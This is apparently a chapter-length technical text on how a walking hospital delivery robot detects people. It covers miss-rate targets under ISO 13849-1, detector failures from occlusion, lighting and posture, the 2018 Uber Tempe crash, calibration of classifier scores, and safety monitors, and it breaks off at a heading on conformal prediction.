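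Designers have a strong incentive to shorten the distance. Parma and colleagues simulated a robot arm working beside recorded human movements for 15,000 seconds (just over four hours). Under the conventional formula, the arm averaged 15% of its normal speed and finished 41 laps of its task. With a controller that used the person's measured acceleration to predict the smallest gap, it finished 994 laps, though it swung well away from its planned path. But if the recogniser misjudges how a person is moving, the predictive controller may let the robot come closer than the conventional formula would, since that formula is still based on the person walking straight at the robot.

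### How many people the robot may miss

The corridor robot's recogniser has to report a person within 0.2 seconds of their coming within 2.27 metres, plus allowances. Failing to do so is a missed detection, even if the recogniser reports the person half a second later or places them at 4 metres when they are at 2.

To set a limit on such misses, suppose the hospital accepts at most 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, the least strict end of PL d. At 20 encounters an hour, this allows 5 × 10⁻⁸ missed detections per encounter, or one in every 20 million encounters.

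Most people the robot fails to recognise would see it coming and step aside. If one miss in 100 leads to injury, and the hospital applies its limit to injuries instead of misses, the target becomes 5 × 10⁻⁶ misses per encounter, or one in 200,000. The recogniser that misses one person in 100 has a miss rate 2,000 times this target and 200,000 times the stricter one, which limits all misses.

The easier target needs justification. Under ISO 13849-1, designers choose the performance level partly by asking whether people can usually avoid the harm. If they settled for PL d because people can step aside, they can't count that ability again when they set the error target. The figure of one injury per 100 misses is also an average over everyone in the corridor, and the share of misses that injure someone may be far higher for patients who use walking frames.

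Both targets also give the recogniser the whole allowance of 10⁻⁶. The stop and the computer can fail too, so in practice the recogniser should get only part of it.

The limit of 10⁻⁶ is an assumption. According to *More safety for humans and machines*, a summary by the sensor maker SICK, the previous edition of ISO 10218 often required PL d for every safety function, while the 2025 edition sets a level for each function according to its risk. A hospital would have to make its own risk assessment, and could reasonably set a stricter limit than a factory where everyone is a healthy adult.

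### Why accuracy per image misleads

A developer might report that a classifier finds people in 99% of images. Suppose the corridor robot's camera takes 15 images a second, so that three arrive within the 0.2 seconds allowed, and the robot stops if the classifier finds a person in any of them. If the misses are independent, so that a miss in one image makes a miss in the next no more likely, the chance of missing someone in all three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁶, which meets the easier target. A fourth image would reduce the chance to 10⁻⁸, which meets the stricter target, but would add 0.14 metres to the required distance.

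The same arithmetic gives absurd results for images taken in quick succession. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes six in 0.2 seconds, and by this arithmetic the robot would miss one person in about six million years of continuous work. But images taken a thirtieth of a second apart are almost the same, so if the classifier fails to find a patient under a grey blanket in one of them, it will very likely fail in the next.

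Now suppose that the classifier misses one person in every 1,000 in all images of that person, however many the robot takes, and that its other misses are independent. Its accuracy per image can still be 99%.

| | All misses independent | One person in 1,000 missed in every image |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per image | 99% | 99% |
| People missed after three images | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
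| People missed after six images | 1 in 1,000,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average time between missed people, using three images | 50,000 hours | About 50 hours |

The persistent misses make up a tenth of missed images but account for almost all the missed people. Taking longer to decide doesn't help those people, and each extra 0.1 seconds uses up 0.21 metres of the distance between the robot and everyone else.

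Bricher and Müller found persistent misses in their tests. The software could not identify a human body at all in certain poses, and it had trouble locating people's arms when they sat far from the camera with their arms stretched out. Bricher and Müller recorded each pose or movement for three minutes, which gave 1,000 samples per body part. For an error target, 1,000 samples of one person holding one pose are closer to one encounter than to 1,000 encounters.

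If the classifier wrongly reports a person in one of every 1,000 empty images, and the robot stops for any single report, it makes 54 false stops an hour. Waiting for two reports in a row would cut this to about one in 19 hours if the errors were independent. But a coat stand that looks like a person in one image probably looks like one in the next, so the robot would still stop for it. Waiting for the second report would also delay stops for real people.

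A useful measure of accuracy is therefore the share of encounters in which the recogniser fails to report a person in time, across different people, places and postures. Showing that a recogniser meets targets this low takes a very large number of encounters, which is one reason developers prefer to count images.

### Whether PFH_D fits a wrong classification

Some safety engineers would object to deriving the target from PFH_D, because that measure was made for parts that break. Ding and colleagues describe how engineers calculate it for a switch. The engineers start with the number of operations after which such switches wear out and the fraction of failures that are dangerous, then estimate how many of those failures the system would detect and how well its duplicate channels are protected against failing together from a common cause.

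None of this applies easily to a classifier. A classifier doesn't wear out, and it normally gives the same answer for the same image. How often it misses people depends on who is in front of it, so moving the robot from an office corridor to a geriatric ward could multiply its failures per hour even if the robot itself didn't change. A second copy of the program makes the same mistakes. Engineers call such errors systematic and usually control them through careful design and testing, without assigning them a failure rate.

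An hourly average can also meet the target while one group is badly protected. Suppose one encounter in 20 is with a wheelchair user, and the recogniser misses one wheelchair user in 10,000 and nobody else. The average over all encounters is one miss in 200,000, which exactly meets the easier target, but wheelchair users face 20 times the risk that target allows.

The argument for requiring a numerical error rate is that a hospital has to decide whether the robot is good enough, and "carefully designed and tested" doesn't tell it how many people the robot will walk into. A patient's broken hip is just as serious whether a classification error or a loose cable caused it. Without a required number, developers could also present 99% accuracy as if it showed that the robot was safe. Bricher and Müller follow this reasoning in practice, using the share of failed detections to help estimate the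 reliability figures that ISO 13849-1 requires. That goes too far, because the share of images in which a classifier fails gives no information about how long a component will last. Putting it into a hardware formula produces a probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH_D) that looks better supported than it is.

Developers need a target for missed detections. They can use 10⁻⁶ an hour to work out how many are tolerable, then state the result as a limit per encounter and keep it separate from the hardware's PFH_D. They should set separate limits for wheelchair users, children, people on the floor and any other group that may be hard to recognise, and recalculate them when the robot moves to a new ward. Meeting these limits would not entitle developers to claim PL d for the recogniser.

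## How recognition of people goes wrong

Person detectors fall far short of the corridor robot's targets even when conditions are easy. *An Affordable AI-Integrated Smart Cane for Multimodal Mobility Assistance* (2026) describes a cane that uses a camera to recognise obstacles for people with impaired sight. In about 120 indoor encounters with people, most of them standing in controlled light, it recognised 91%. At that rate the corridor robot would miss almost two of the 20 people it is assumed to meet each hour, while the easier of its two targets allows one miss in 200,000.

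Recognition software misses people much more often in difficult cases. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, reports a test in a laboratory at Fraunhofer IKS, where three ceiling cameras filmed people working around a robot arm. People appeared 7,532 times in the test images, which deliberately included many hard cases. The software missed 1,897 of these appearances, or 25%.

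They then calculated that combining nine consecutive images would bring the error below 10⁻⁵, the limit for PL b, because 0.25⁹ is about 4 × 10⁻⁶. They note that this works only if the misses are independent. The calculation also compares the chance of missing a person, which is per encounter, with a limit per hour. At 20 encounters an hour, 4 × 10⁻⁶ per person becomes 8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, eight times the limit. Nine images would take the corridor robot 0.6 seconds, during which it and a walking person would come 1.26 metres closer.

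Another image can help if the recogniser missed a person because of a brief problem such as blur, which may be gone a fifteenth of a second later. It is less likely to help if a bed hides the person's legs, because the bed will still be there.

### Partly hidden people

A classifier's score for "person" depends on features such as a head, shoulders and legs in roughly the right arrangement. When something hides some of these features (occlusion), the score drops and may fall below the threshold. One of the people Kurzidem and colleagues' software missed was carrying a box that hid most of their body from the camera.

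Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, measured how hidden body parts affect the detection of pedestrians. They ran eight detectors on street images from 31 European cities, with 194,909 pedestrians labelled to show which of 17 points on each body were visible. At a threshold of 0.5, a pedestrian detector called ALFNet missed 44% of the pedestrians. Its miss rate was about 30 percentage points higher for people with a hidden ankle than for people whose ankle was visible. The difference was 22 points for a hip and only 4 or 5 for an eye.

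This doesn't prove that ankles matter more to the detector than faces, because an eye can be out of view when someone is facing away, whereas a hidden ankle often means that an object is covering much of the legs. But hospital corridors are full of objects that cover legs. The choice of detector also makes a large difference. Cascade R-CNN, the best in the test, missed 8% of people overall, and a hidden hip added only 8 percentage points to its miss rate.

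Occlusion often delays detection. When a nurse steps out from behind a linen trolley, only her shoulder and arm are visible at first. The recogniser may not detect her until most of her body is in view, when she is already well inside the 2.27 metres that the robot needs. Kurzidem and colleagues address this by watching the cell from several angles. Two cameras on a robot's head are too close together to provide such different views, so a trolley that blocks one will usually block the other.

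The robot can also block its own view. Suppose its camera is 1.6 metres above the floor, and the far edge of its tray is 1 metre high and 0.6 metres in front of the camera. The tray then hides the floor directly ahead for the first 1.6 metres. At a distance of 1 metre, it hides everything lower than 0.6 metres, so the camera cannot see a patient who has fallen there.

### People who are too close

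A robot may fail to recognise a person who is very close to it. If its camera has a vertical field of view of 60 degrees, the image covers a height of 2.6 metres at a distance of 2.27 metres, enough for a whole person. At half a metre it covers 58 centimetres, little more than a torso. A classifier trained on pictures of whole people may not recognise a nurse when the image shows only blue cloth. Many depth sensors are also unreliable below a minimum distance.

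A recogniser can miss a person who is so close to the camera that only part of their body is in the image. During a handover, for example, the robot stops correctly for a nurse at 2 metres, but her head and legs leave the image when she steps forward to take the tray. If the recogniser no longer detects her and the robot treats that as permission to continue, it walks into her. The robot should hold its stop until it has tracked her moving away or has other evidence that the space in front of it is empty. Street images are of little use for estimating how often this failure happens, because the pedestrians in them are usually many metres from the camera.

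### Unusual postures and clothes

Most pictures used to train person detectors show people standing or walking. Kurzidem and colleagues blame this for their software's failure to recognise people who crouched or lay down, and give the example of someone bending to tie a shoe. They found a similar problem with clothing that changes a person's appearance, such as a fire-protection suit.

Smaller differences in posture matter too. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors more often missed people whose legs were straight and close together, which usually means they were standing still. The detectors also more often missed people seen from the side, which is how a robot normally sees someone crossing its path.

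These misses tend to last as long as the person holds the posture, and the robot keeps walking with no sign of a fault. They can also begin after the robot has started tracking someone: if a patient collapses, the recogniser may stop detecting them just as they become unable to move out of the way. The robot should therefore assume that a person who disappears from an open stretch of corridor is still there.

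### Poor light, glare and steam

In dim light a camera collects less light for each pixel, so random noise becomes more prominent and the difference between a dark coat and a dark wall shrinks. Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, tested eight detectors on street images from day and night. On average, the detectors missed 19% of adults by day and 38% at night. Cascade R-CNN's miss rate rose only from 4.5% to 6.8%, while ALFNet's rose from 27% to 65%. Results may differ in a hospital corridor with night lighting, but a developer who has tested the robot only in daytime can't assume that its error rate will stay the same after dark.

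Glare makes part of the image so bright that detail is lost. Someone standing in front of a sunlit window may appear as a black outline or partly vanish. Reflections from polished floors and glass doors can make the recogniser detect a person in the wrong place.

Steam from a food trolley or a washroom scatters light and reduces contrast. It can also appear to a depth sensor as a solid object in mid-air, so the same cloud may cause a false stop or hide a patient. Glare and steam occur at particular places and times, so a short trial can easily miss them. One reviewer of Bricher and Müller's robot-arm study objected that it assumed controlled lighting and limited occlusion, conditions that are rare on a factory floor.

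### Blur from the robot's own steps

A walking robot's head jolts when a foot lands. If the camera turns while it is taking a picture, everything in the picture smears.

Dim light adds noise and also makes motion blur worse, because the camera needs a longer exposure. Suppose the head turns at 30 degrees a second on landing and the camera has 1,280 pixels across 90 degrees. With an exposure of a fiftieth of a second, the view shifts by 0.6 degrees, or about 9 pixels. At 2.27 metres, an adult's shoulders span about 160 pixels and a hand about 36, so the blur hardly affects the torso but is a quarter as wide as the hand. In bright light, the exposure could be a two-hundredth of a second, which would reduce the blur to about 2 pixels.

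As the robot walks, reports of a person would appear and disappear in time with its steps. A developer won't see this when testing the camera on a wheeled cart or on a robot that is standing still.

### Answers that arrive late

Recognition takes time, so its results always show where people were a moment earlier. Another of Bricher and Müller's reviewers considered their software's delays, which reached about 0.8 seconds, too long for people and robots to work together in real time. A walking person covers 1.28 metres in 0.8 seconds, so the robot may respond to a visitor's earlier position when she is already beside it.

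The delay also varies. The computer may take longer when the corridor is crowded or when the computer itself is hot, and the average delay doesn't show either effect. In the worst case, the video freezes on an image of an empty corridor, and the recogniser keeps reporting that nobody is there, which is correct for that image. Timestamping every image and rejecting old ones prevents this, provided that the robot treats a rejected image as a reason to stop.

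### Which people detectors miss more often

Li and colleagues measured whether pedestrian detectors miss some groups of people more often than others. They took 8,311 images from four collections of street scenes and labelled the pedestrians by sex and as adults or children. One collection already had labels for skin tone. They left out people who were under 50 pixels tall or more than slightly hidden, so heavy occlusion doesn't explain the differences. The table gives the share of each group that the detectors missed.

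| Group | Average of eight detectors | Cascade R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 5.1% |
| Children | 43.9% | 26.6% |
| Men | 20.3% | 3.9% |
| Women | 21.5% | 4.2% |
| Light-skinned people | 30.2% | 5.2% |
| Dark-skinned people | 29.7% | 3.0% |

These rates somewhat overstate the danger. A detection counted only if the software's box overlapped the true box around the person by more than half, but a robot would still stop for a badly placed box.

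All eight detectors missed children more often than adults, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image collection. This is good evidence, although it includes only 591 children, compared with 19,524 adults. Choosing a more accurate detector doesn't close the gap. Cascade R-CNN missed children five times as often as adults, while PRNet, the least accurate of the eight for adults, missed children 1.4 times as often as adults.

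Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect than adults because they take up less of the image. If so, the gap may narrow in a corridor, where a child 2 metres away fills much of the picture. But a trolley or the edge of the robot's tray can also hide a child more easily than an adult.

The evidence on skin tone is much less clear, and Li and colleagues' result changed between versions of their paper. The first version reported that detectors missed dark-skinned people 7.5 percentage points more often than light-skinned people. *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the revised version, reports that detectors missed light-skinned people 0.4 points more often on average, a difference that was not significant (see table). However, three of the four general-purpose detectors missed significantly more light-skinned people.

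*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which used a newer general-purpose detector called YOLO11-l, also reports better results for darker skin and only slight differences by gender and ethnicity. But Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite earlier research in which detectors were less precise for darker-skinned people in low light. These tests show no consistent gap, but the detector on a particular hospital's robot could still have one.

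The average difference in miss rate between women and men was negligible by day but grew to 3.4 percentage points at night, when six of the eight detectors missed significantly more women than men. A developer who compared the groups only in good light would not have found this difference.

Recognising wheelchair users matters more for the corridor robot than for most machines, but less is known about how often detectors miss them. Large collections of traffic images usually put all pedestrians in one category, so nobody can use them to calculate a separate miss rate for wheelchair users. For this reason, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) published about 28,000 labelled images of people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in *PMMA*.

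The new images still don't show how much more often an ordinary detector misses someone in a wheelchair. Liu and colleagues retrained seven detectors on them and tested how well each distinguished nine categories, such as a person pushing an empty wheelchair. The test counts mistaking a wheelchair user for a cane user as an error, although a robot would stop for either. The images show graduate students acting out the roles in a car park, taken by a camera on a pole 4 metres high. Liu and colleagues mention an older collection of 17,000 images of people with mobility aids in a hospital, which would be a better starting point for the corridor robot.

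### The Uber crash in Tempe

Recognising people involves tracking them as well as detecting them in each image. Software called a tracker links the detections into a path, from which the machine estimates where the person is going. If the tracker loses someone and starts again, it no longer has their earlier positions and can't immediately calculate their speed.

This contributed to a death on the evening of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car struck a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph (20 metres a second), with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, obtained the car's recorded data. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

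| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
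| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Radar detected the woman first, and the later classifications came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Each time the classification changed, the system didn't use her earlier positions to predict her path, and it usually treated her as a stationary object that had just appeared. When a classification lasted long enough for the system to use her movement again, the system predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design didn't allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

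At 1.5 seconds the system planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the system recognised an emergency but didn't brake. Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so it had programmed the system to hold back for one second in an emergency while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. The system didn't alert the operator when this second began.

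When the one-second delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake as hard as possible just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, killing her.

The car had time to stop. Uber limited its deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how quickly the deceleration could build up. Within these limits, a car at that speed needs roughly 42 metres to stop. The woman was more than 100 metres away when the radar first detected her, and still about 46 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact. Even then, a correct prediction would have come just early enough for the car to stop.

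The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It did not name the recognition software as the probable cause, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It also criticised Uber for switching off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during tests. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed the sensors worked perfectly, that system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

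Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, to account for people crossing anywhere, and to brake without the one-second wait. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a newer version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the wait, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

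### Detected but not protected

Uber's car detected an object for 5.6 seconds, but to avoid hitting the woman, the software also had to classify the object consistently, predict its path and brake. For a protective stop, this counts as a missed detection because the system never identified a human, even though a developer who counted only how often the sensors picked something up would have recorded a success.

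The same thing could happen in the hospital with a patient pushing a drip stand. Suppose the developers want to avoid false stops, so they require three "person" results in a row. If the classifier returns "person", "person", "trolley" over and over, the robot never stops, although two-thirds of the results are right. A rule that required "person" in any three of the last five results would stop the robot at the fourth image.

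A one-second wait like Uber's would be just as harmful indoors, because the robot and a walking person would come 2.1 metres closer in that time, nearly all of the 2.27 metres between them.

A lost track can also shrink the separation distance. The person's walking accounts for 1.92 of the 2.27 metres. If a nurse passes behind a trolley and the tracker starts again with her speed set to zero, the formula gives only 0.35 metres, and the robot will keep walking until it is almost touching her. A new track should therefore start at the standard walking speed of 1.6 metres a second and keep that speed until measurements justify a lower one.

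### Deliberate deception

People can also make a recogniser fail on purpose. Some visual patterns lower a detector's score for a person or an object without confusing a human observer. Li and colleagues mention a system for generating billboards that could make a self-driving car steer wrongly. An attacker may also interfere with the signals that reach a sensor, so that a person disappears from the data or one appears who isn't there.

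A robot that stops because it detects a person who isn't there is safer than one that fails to detect someone, but it could still block a corridor during an emergency.

Breaking into the robot's software is potentially worse, because an intruder doesn't have to fool the classifier. Someone with enough access could raise the classifier's threshold, replay old images or block the command to stop. If a hospital's robots share the same software and network, one intrusion could affect all of them. A reviewer of Bricher and Müller's study pointed out that the network connections between its modules could create such weaknesses, which the paper hadn't discussed. The Siemens cell also sends its stop command to the robot by radio and through the robot's onboard software, so the radio link and the software both need protection.

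An average error rate does not measure how well a recogniser withstands deliberate attacks. A miss rate of one in 200,000 applies to the mixture of people, clothes and lighting in ordinary encounters, but an attacker chooses the situation and can keep trying until something works. If a pattern reliably defeats the recogniser, the miss rate for whoever carries it is close to 100%, however rarely the robot misses anyone else. The overall rate then depends on how many people use the pattern, which no test of the recogniser can predict.

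Defenders consider what an attacker could reach and what the robot would do next. They can train the classifier on manipulated images, which helps against similar patterns but doesn't guarantee protection against new ones. They can also compare sensors that work in different ways, and treat impossible events, such as a person vanishing from an empty corridor, as a reason for caution. The standard measures against intrusion are to accept only commands and updates whose sender the robot can verify, close unused connections, and keep the safety controller separate from the hospital's general network. Defenders also hire people to attack the robot and find its weaknesses.

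For a hospital, intrusion probably deserves more of this effort than printed patterns, because an intruder can endanger every patient the robots meet, while someone who wears a pattern mainly endangers themselves. But security has to be maintained after the robot is delivered, and that conflicts with the way engineers approve safety functions. A weakness in the software may need to be corrected within days, but any change to the recogniser can alter which people it misses. The developers therefore need recognition tests that they can repeat quickly after each update, and the hospital needs a way to run without the robots until the results are in.

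## Measuring doubt and acting on it

Suppose the corridor robot's classifier gives a coat stand a score of 0.05 for "person" and a patient under a grey blanket 0.02. If those scores were probabilities, the robot ought to stop for both, since a 2% chance of walking into a patient is far too high. But classifier scores aren't normally probabilities, so the developers first have to find out how often an object with a score of 0.02 is a person.

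### Why a score is not a probability

For each object, the classifier calculates a positive or negative number z, of any size, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The formula makes the score look like a percentage, but the score isn't based on a count of how often the classifier is right. Training also pushes scores towards 0 or 1, even where the evidence is weak. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) credits Guo and colleagues with finding that deep networks, the usual type of image classifier, are systematically overconfident.

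The score also depends on the share of training pictures that showed people. Suppose half of them did, and half of the pictures that scored 0.5 showed a person. The corridor robot passes 20 people and 120 objects an hour (both assumed), so people are rarer there than in the training pictures, and only one in seven of the things it scored 0.5 would be a person.

A recogniser is calibrated if its scores match what actually happens. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of predictions with a score of 0.8 that are correct about 80% of the time. To check this, developers run the recogniser on labelled images that they kept out of training and sort its detections into bins by score. They then compare the average score in each bin with the share of detections that really are people. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) gives the usual summary figure, the expected calibration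 error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

N is the number of detections, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of those that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is their average score. Suppose one bin holds 60 detections with an average score of 0.9, of which 80% are people, and another holds 40 with an average score of 0.3, of which 40% are people. Both bins are off by 0.1, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.1. ECE treats the two errors alike, but only the second is dangerous, because it understates the chance that a detection is a person.

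*Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) describes a check that also sorts detections by the position and size of their boxes. On the corridor robot, the check could show that scores are too low near the floor, where a fallen patient would be.

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides z by a constant that developers fit to labelled data. With a constant of 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and a score of 0.0001 becomes 0.01. The correction can't change the order of the scores, so the patient under the blanket would still rank below the coat stand. The labelled data must also come from the conditions in which the robot will work, and *Generalization Under Scrutiny* warns that calibration often fails when conditions change.

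### The probability at which the robot should stop

Let p be the calibrated probability that an object is human, H the cost of a missed human and F the cost of a false stop. If the robot carries on, the expected cost is p × H. If it stops, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

p × H > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (H + F)

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, derive the same rule for car cameras. They write it as 1 / (1 + λ), where λ is the number of false alarms the user accepts to avoid one miss.

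If H is 10,000 times F, the threshold is 1/10,001, so the robot should stop for anything with more than about one chance in 10,000 of being a person. If each false stop lasts 10 seconds, this ratio makes a missed detection as bad as 28 hours of delay. If one miss in 100 injures someone, as assumed earlier, an injury is as bad as 116 days of lost robot time. Many hospitals would consider a broken hip worse than that, which would lower the threshold further.

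The formula assumes that stopping prevents the harm and causes none of its own, which may not be true of a robot that has to balance. It also applies to only one object at a time. If all 120 objects an hour scored just below the threshold of 10⁻⁴, the robot would mistake 0.012 people an hour for objects, or one every 83 hours. The easier of the robot's two error targets allows one every 10,000 hours, so this threshold meets the target only if most objects score far below the threshold.

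Calibration is hard to check at probabilities this low. Among 10,000 objects that each have a true probability of 10⁻⁴ of being a person, the developers should expect to find one person. To measure the rate to within about 20%, they would need roughly 100 people, which means collecting a million objects with scores near the threshold. At 120 objects an hour, this would take almost a year of continuous operation, even if every object had a score in that range.

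The expected calibration error (ECE) is of little help here because even a large relative error in a low score barely changes it. If one in 1,000 objects with a score of 0.0001 is a person, the true risk is ten times the score, but the gap adds at most 0.0009 to the ECE. Taylor and colleagues report an ECE of 0.11 percentage points (0.0011) on street images, which is very good for most purposes but still 11 times the threshold of 0.0001.

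Their result is worse in fog. Among boxes with an estimated probability of about 9.1% of being a real object, 17% were real, so a user who set the threshold there would have accepted almost twice the intended risk. Their evaluation is unfinished, and the highest cost ratio in their plan is 100, which gives a threshold of about 1%. Their detector also discards every box with a raw score below 0.001 before it calculates any probability, so it may miss some people whatever threshold the user sets.

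### Places without a score

The formula requires a value of p for every place where a person might be, but a detector assigns confidence scores only to the boxes it draws. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that missed detections have no confidence score, so an ordinary calibration check leaves them out.

*Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk, 2025) tested how well object detectors' outputs indicate whether the space outside their bounding boxes is empty. For random patches of street images, it compared the detector's probability that the patch was free of objects with whether it really was. Two well-known detectors had a calibration error of 0.99, where the worst possible value is 1.

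They then trained a model to estimate the density of objects across an image. Adding up the density over a patch gives Λ, the expected number of objects centred there, and the probability that the patch contains no object centre is e^(−Λ). One version of the model had a calibration error of only 0.003 for patches of 1,000 pixels.

A robot's path must be clear of every part of a person, including arms and legs. When Riedlinger and colleagues required patches to be clear of every part of an object, the error rose to between 0.05 and 0.12 on the street images and between 0.09 and 0.18 on images from a small robot. The model was also somewhat worse than the two standard detectors at finding objects. It estimates a more useful quantity than they do, but not yet precisely enough for a threshold of 10⁻⁴.

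### Comparing several models

Since calibration can't be verified at the threshold, developers add monitors that check for other signs that the recogniser may be wrong. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, judge a monitor by the hazard it removes, the hazard that remains and the useful work it prevents. They add that the results hold only for the recogniser and setting tested. Developers therefore need to retest a monitor that works well in a factory before using it in a hospital.

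One kind of monitor runs several separately trained models on the same image and groups the boxes that overlap. Disagreement between the models is a sign of doubt. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations* describes averaging their scores and counting a model that draws no box as 0. If one model in five gives a patient a score of 0.9 and the others draw no box, the average is 0.18. An ordinary threshold of 0.5 would discard that correct detection, so using the highest score is safer for a protective stop.

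This monitor catches people whom some models find and others miss, perhaps because those people score close to the detection threshold. It doesn't catch people whom all the models miss, and models trained on the same pictures tend to miss the same people. Kurzidem and colleagues recommend combining several models to reduce missed detections, but another experiment from Fraunhofer IKS suggests that a second person detector adds little.

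In *Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (2023), Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues ran pairs of person detectors on 11,691 everyday photographs. They counted how often the second detector flagged an image in which the first had missed someone. They then replaced the second detector with one trained to find body parts.

| First detector | Images with a missed person | Flagged using a second person detector | Flagged using a body-part detector |
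|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 3,885 | 10% | 44% |
| YOLOX | 3,221 | 20% | 40% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 3,903 | 3% | 42% |

### Looking for body parts

A body-part monitor compares the output of two detectors. One draws boxes around whole people, and the other draws boxes around heads, hands, feet and other parts. If the monitor finds a hand that isn't inside any person's box, for example, this suggests that the first detector has missed someone. The monitor can therefore help detect a nurse behind a linen trolley when only her arm is visible.

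The body-part detector flagged far more of the missed people than the second person detector, though it still left more than half of the images unflagged. It also raised more false alarms, in 228 to 495 images compared with 20 to 110. For a protective stop, catching more of the missed people seems worth the extra false alarms.

Schwaiger and colleagues also trained a single model on people and body parts together. It did slightly better, flagging 45% to 52% of the images in which it had missed someone, and the robot only has to run one model instead of two.

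The reverse check is much less useful. A box marking a person might be a false detection if no body parts are detected inside it, but the monitor was poor at recognising these errors, and in some tests it would have discarded more correct detections than false ones. Developers should therefore use body-part detections only to add a stop, never to cancel one.

A body-part monitor can't detect a person whose body parts are all hidden. A patient under a blanket may show only part of a face, and thick protective clothing can make hands and feet unrecognisable.

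### Detecting unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution input is sensor data unlike the data developers used to train and test the recogniser. A monitor for such inputs scores how unfamiliar each image is. Developers set a limit using ordinary images, and the monitor flags any image that scores above it. One method, used in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026), calculates the score from gradients, which measure how strongly small changes to a model's internal settings would affect its output.

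A check for unfamiliar images can catch steam, a damaged lens or a kind of room missing from the training data. It covers more than the camera monitor in NVIDIA's blueprint, which detects poor-quality images, because a sharp image can also be unfamiliar.

However, an unfamiliar image may be harmless, and a familiar one may contain a person whom the recogniser misses. For example, a well-lit hospital corridor is an ordinary scene, but the recogniser may miss a person under a grey blanket in a wheelchair. Tests can also make these monitors look better than they are. Thumm and colleagues report that their image monitor scored 0.998, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. But the unfamiliar images in that test were of tigers, which are much easier to tell from people than a crouching nurse is from a standing one.

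The limit also determines how often the monitor interrupts normal work. Thumm and colleagues set theirs so that the monitor flags about 10% of ordinary inputs. On the corridor robot, which takes 15 images a second, that rate would produce about three flags every two seconds, so the robot couldn't stop for every one.

### Remembering people

A recogniser that treats each image separately loses a person as soon as it fails to detect them. A tracker can keep the detection for a while. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the car's tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash with a stopped car ahead.

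Counting misses is a poor way to decide that someone has left. Suppose the corridor robot is 99% sure that a patient is in front of it, and the recogniser normally misses a person in one image out of 100. If the misses were independent, three images in a row without a detection would reduce the probability that she is still there to just under 10⁻⁴, and the robot would start moving again after a fifth of a second. But if she has crouched, and the recogniser misses crouching people in every image, those three images provide almost no information about whether she has left.

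To keep the detection until there is evidence that the person has gone, the tracker can follow four steps:

1. When the recogniser detects someone, the tracker stores their position.
2. If the person disappears from the images, the tracker enlarges the area where they could be by 1.6 metres for every second that passes.
3. The tracker removes part of that area only when a sensor confirms that it is empty, for example when a depth sensor measures bare floor there.
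4. It deletes the detection when it has seen the person move away, or when no part of the area is left.

This protects a patient who collapses or a visitor who steps behind a trolley after the robot has detected them, but not anyone the recogniser never detected.

The tracker also keeps false detections. If the recogniser once labels a coat stand as a person, no sensor will ever measure empty space there, so the detection stays until a second look or a member of staff corrects it. Deleting detections after a fixed time would endanger anyone who stays still for longer. Uncertainty about a hidden person's position also grows quickly. After five seconds, they could be anywhere within 8 metres, which in a corridor may include every route the robot could take.

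### Conformal prediction

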